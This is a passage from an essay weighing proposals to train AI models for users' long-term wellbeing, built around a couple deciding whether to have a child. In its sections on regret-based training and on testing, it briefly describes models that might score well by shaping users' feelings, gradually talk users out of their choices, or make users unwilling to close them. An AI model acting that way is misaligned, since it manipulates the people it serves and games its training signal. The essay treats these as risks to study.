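Some researchers want developers to go further and train models for wellbeing directly. *Position* calls for at least one widely available mode that aims at people's long-term wellbeing, alongside the ordinary mode. It also proposes letting users decide how far a model may push back by choosing among three roles. A concierge would do what they asked, a collaborator would think the problem through with them, and a coach would challenge them. For the couple, the concierge would book the clinic, the collaborator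 would help them compare their reasons, and the coach might ask how a baby would fit with the medical training one of them had promised to finish.

Such a mode needs a training signal that accounts for effects beyond the next answer. *Position* gives the example of someone who keeps asking whether an ambiguous romantic interest is serious. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but hearing it for weeks can stop the person from facing the facts. The easiest signal to build would score single replies for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as considering another person's point of view. A harder one would use a model that predicts from the early part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest would require following people over time and rewarding the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

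Regret is a better measure than a thumbs-up, but it would be a poor guide to how the AI should treat the couple. Few parents would regret having a child they love, even if they had become less happy. A childless couple whose longing had faded might have no regrets either. The AI could score well whichever way it steered them, and better if it also influenced their feelings afterwards.

The proposal's main defence against the charge of paternalism is that users can override the model or leave the mode. It would also have companies disclose what each mode optimises and have auditors check the defaults and labels, since defaults and labels can steer people too. These safeguards are reasonable for a chatbot that users can close, but not for a system that could make them unwilling to do so.

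Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a larger group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, make a similar case in *Positive Alignment*. They compare today's safety work to twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness much more than what makes a good life. They argue that a model can satisfy every safety rule and still flatter or distract people. They want developers to add more examples of wise and considerate behaviour to training data and to test whether models help people thrive.

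Laukkonen and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by distinguishing consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. They compare a system that gives consented guidance to a lawyer or a doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to them. They say that people who want a model that only follows instructions should be able to have one. Unlike Yudkowsky, they do not assume that everyone's idea of a good life would converge if people thought for long enough, so they want many communities and institutions to shape AI.

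Consent is less clear than this distinction suggests. Suppose the couple turned on a wellbeing mode two years ago to help them sleep better and drink less, and now tell it that they want a child. They asked for guidance towards a healthier life, but it is doubtful that they agreed to let the system discourage parenthood. A sensible system would ask for their consent again before giving advice on something so different. A community's values can also conflict with a member's wishes. If the couple belonged to a religious community that prized large families, a model adapted to its values might press them to have a child they did not want.

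### Measuring how models handle the conflict

Developers who train models for wellbeing need to know what those models do when a user's wellbeing conflicts with the user's choice, but existing tests mostly don't measure this. Laukkonen and colleagues write that benchmarks for positive outcomes are only beginning to emerge. In one early example, Hilliard and colleagues (2025) scored 28 language models on seven areas of human flourishing, including relationships, health and meaning. The best model scored 72 out of 100. A high score shows that a model gives good answers in these areas, but not whether it would drop the subject once a user had made up their mind.

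Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) presents Sharma and colleagues' analysis of conversations in which Claude might undermine people's own judgement, and reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. But the analysis did not measure how often Claude deferred to a choice that was likely to make someone worse off.

Models' forecasts may not deserve much deference yet. *Position* cites research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. Studies of parenthood conflict on whether children make the average parent more or less happy, so a current model's forecast of this couple's next twenty years would be mostly guesswork.

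A test built around the couple could vary one thing at a time: whether the predicted loss of happiness is small or severe, whether the couple have already heard the forecast, and whether they ask for advice or only for the address of a clinic. A model that respected them would mention a serious risk they did not know about, but would not repeat it each time they asked for help. The test would also have to run over weeks of conversation, because a model could give them the address on the first day and still gradually talk them out of going.
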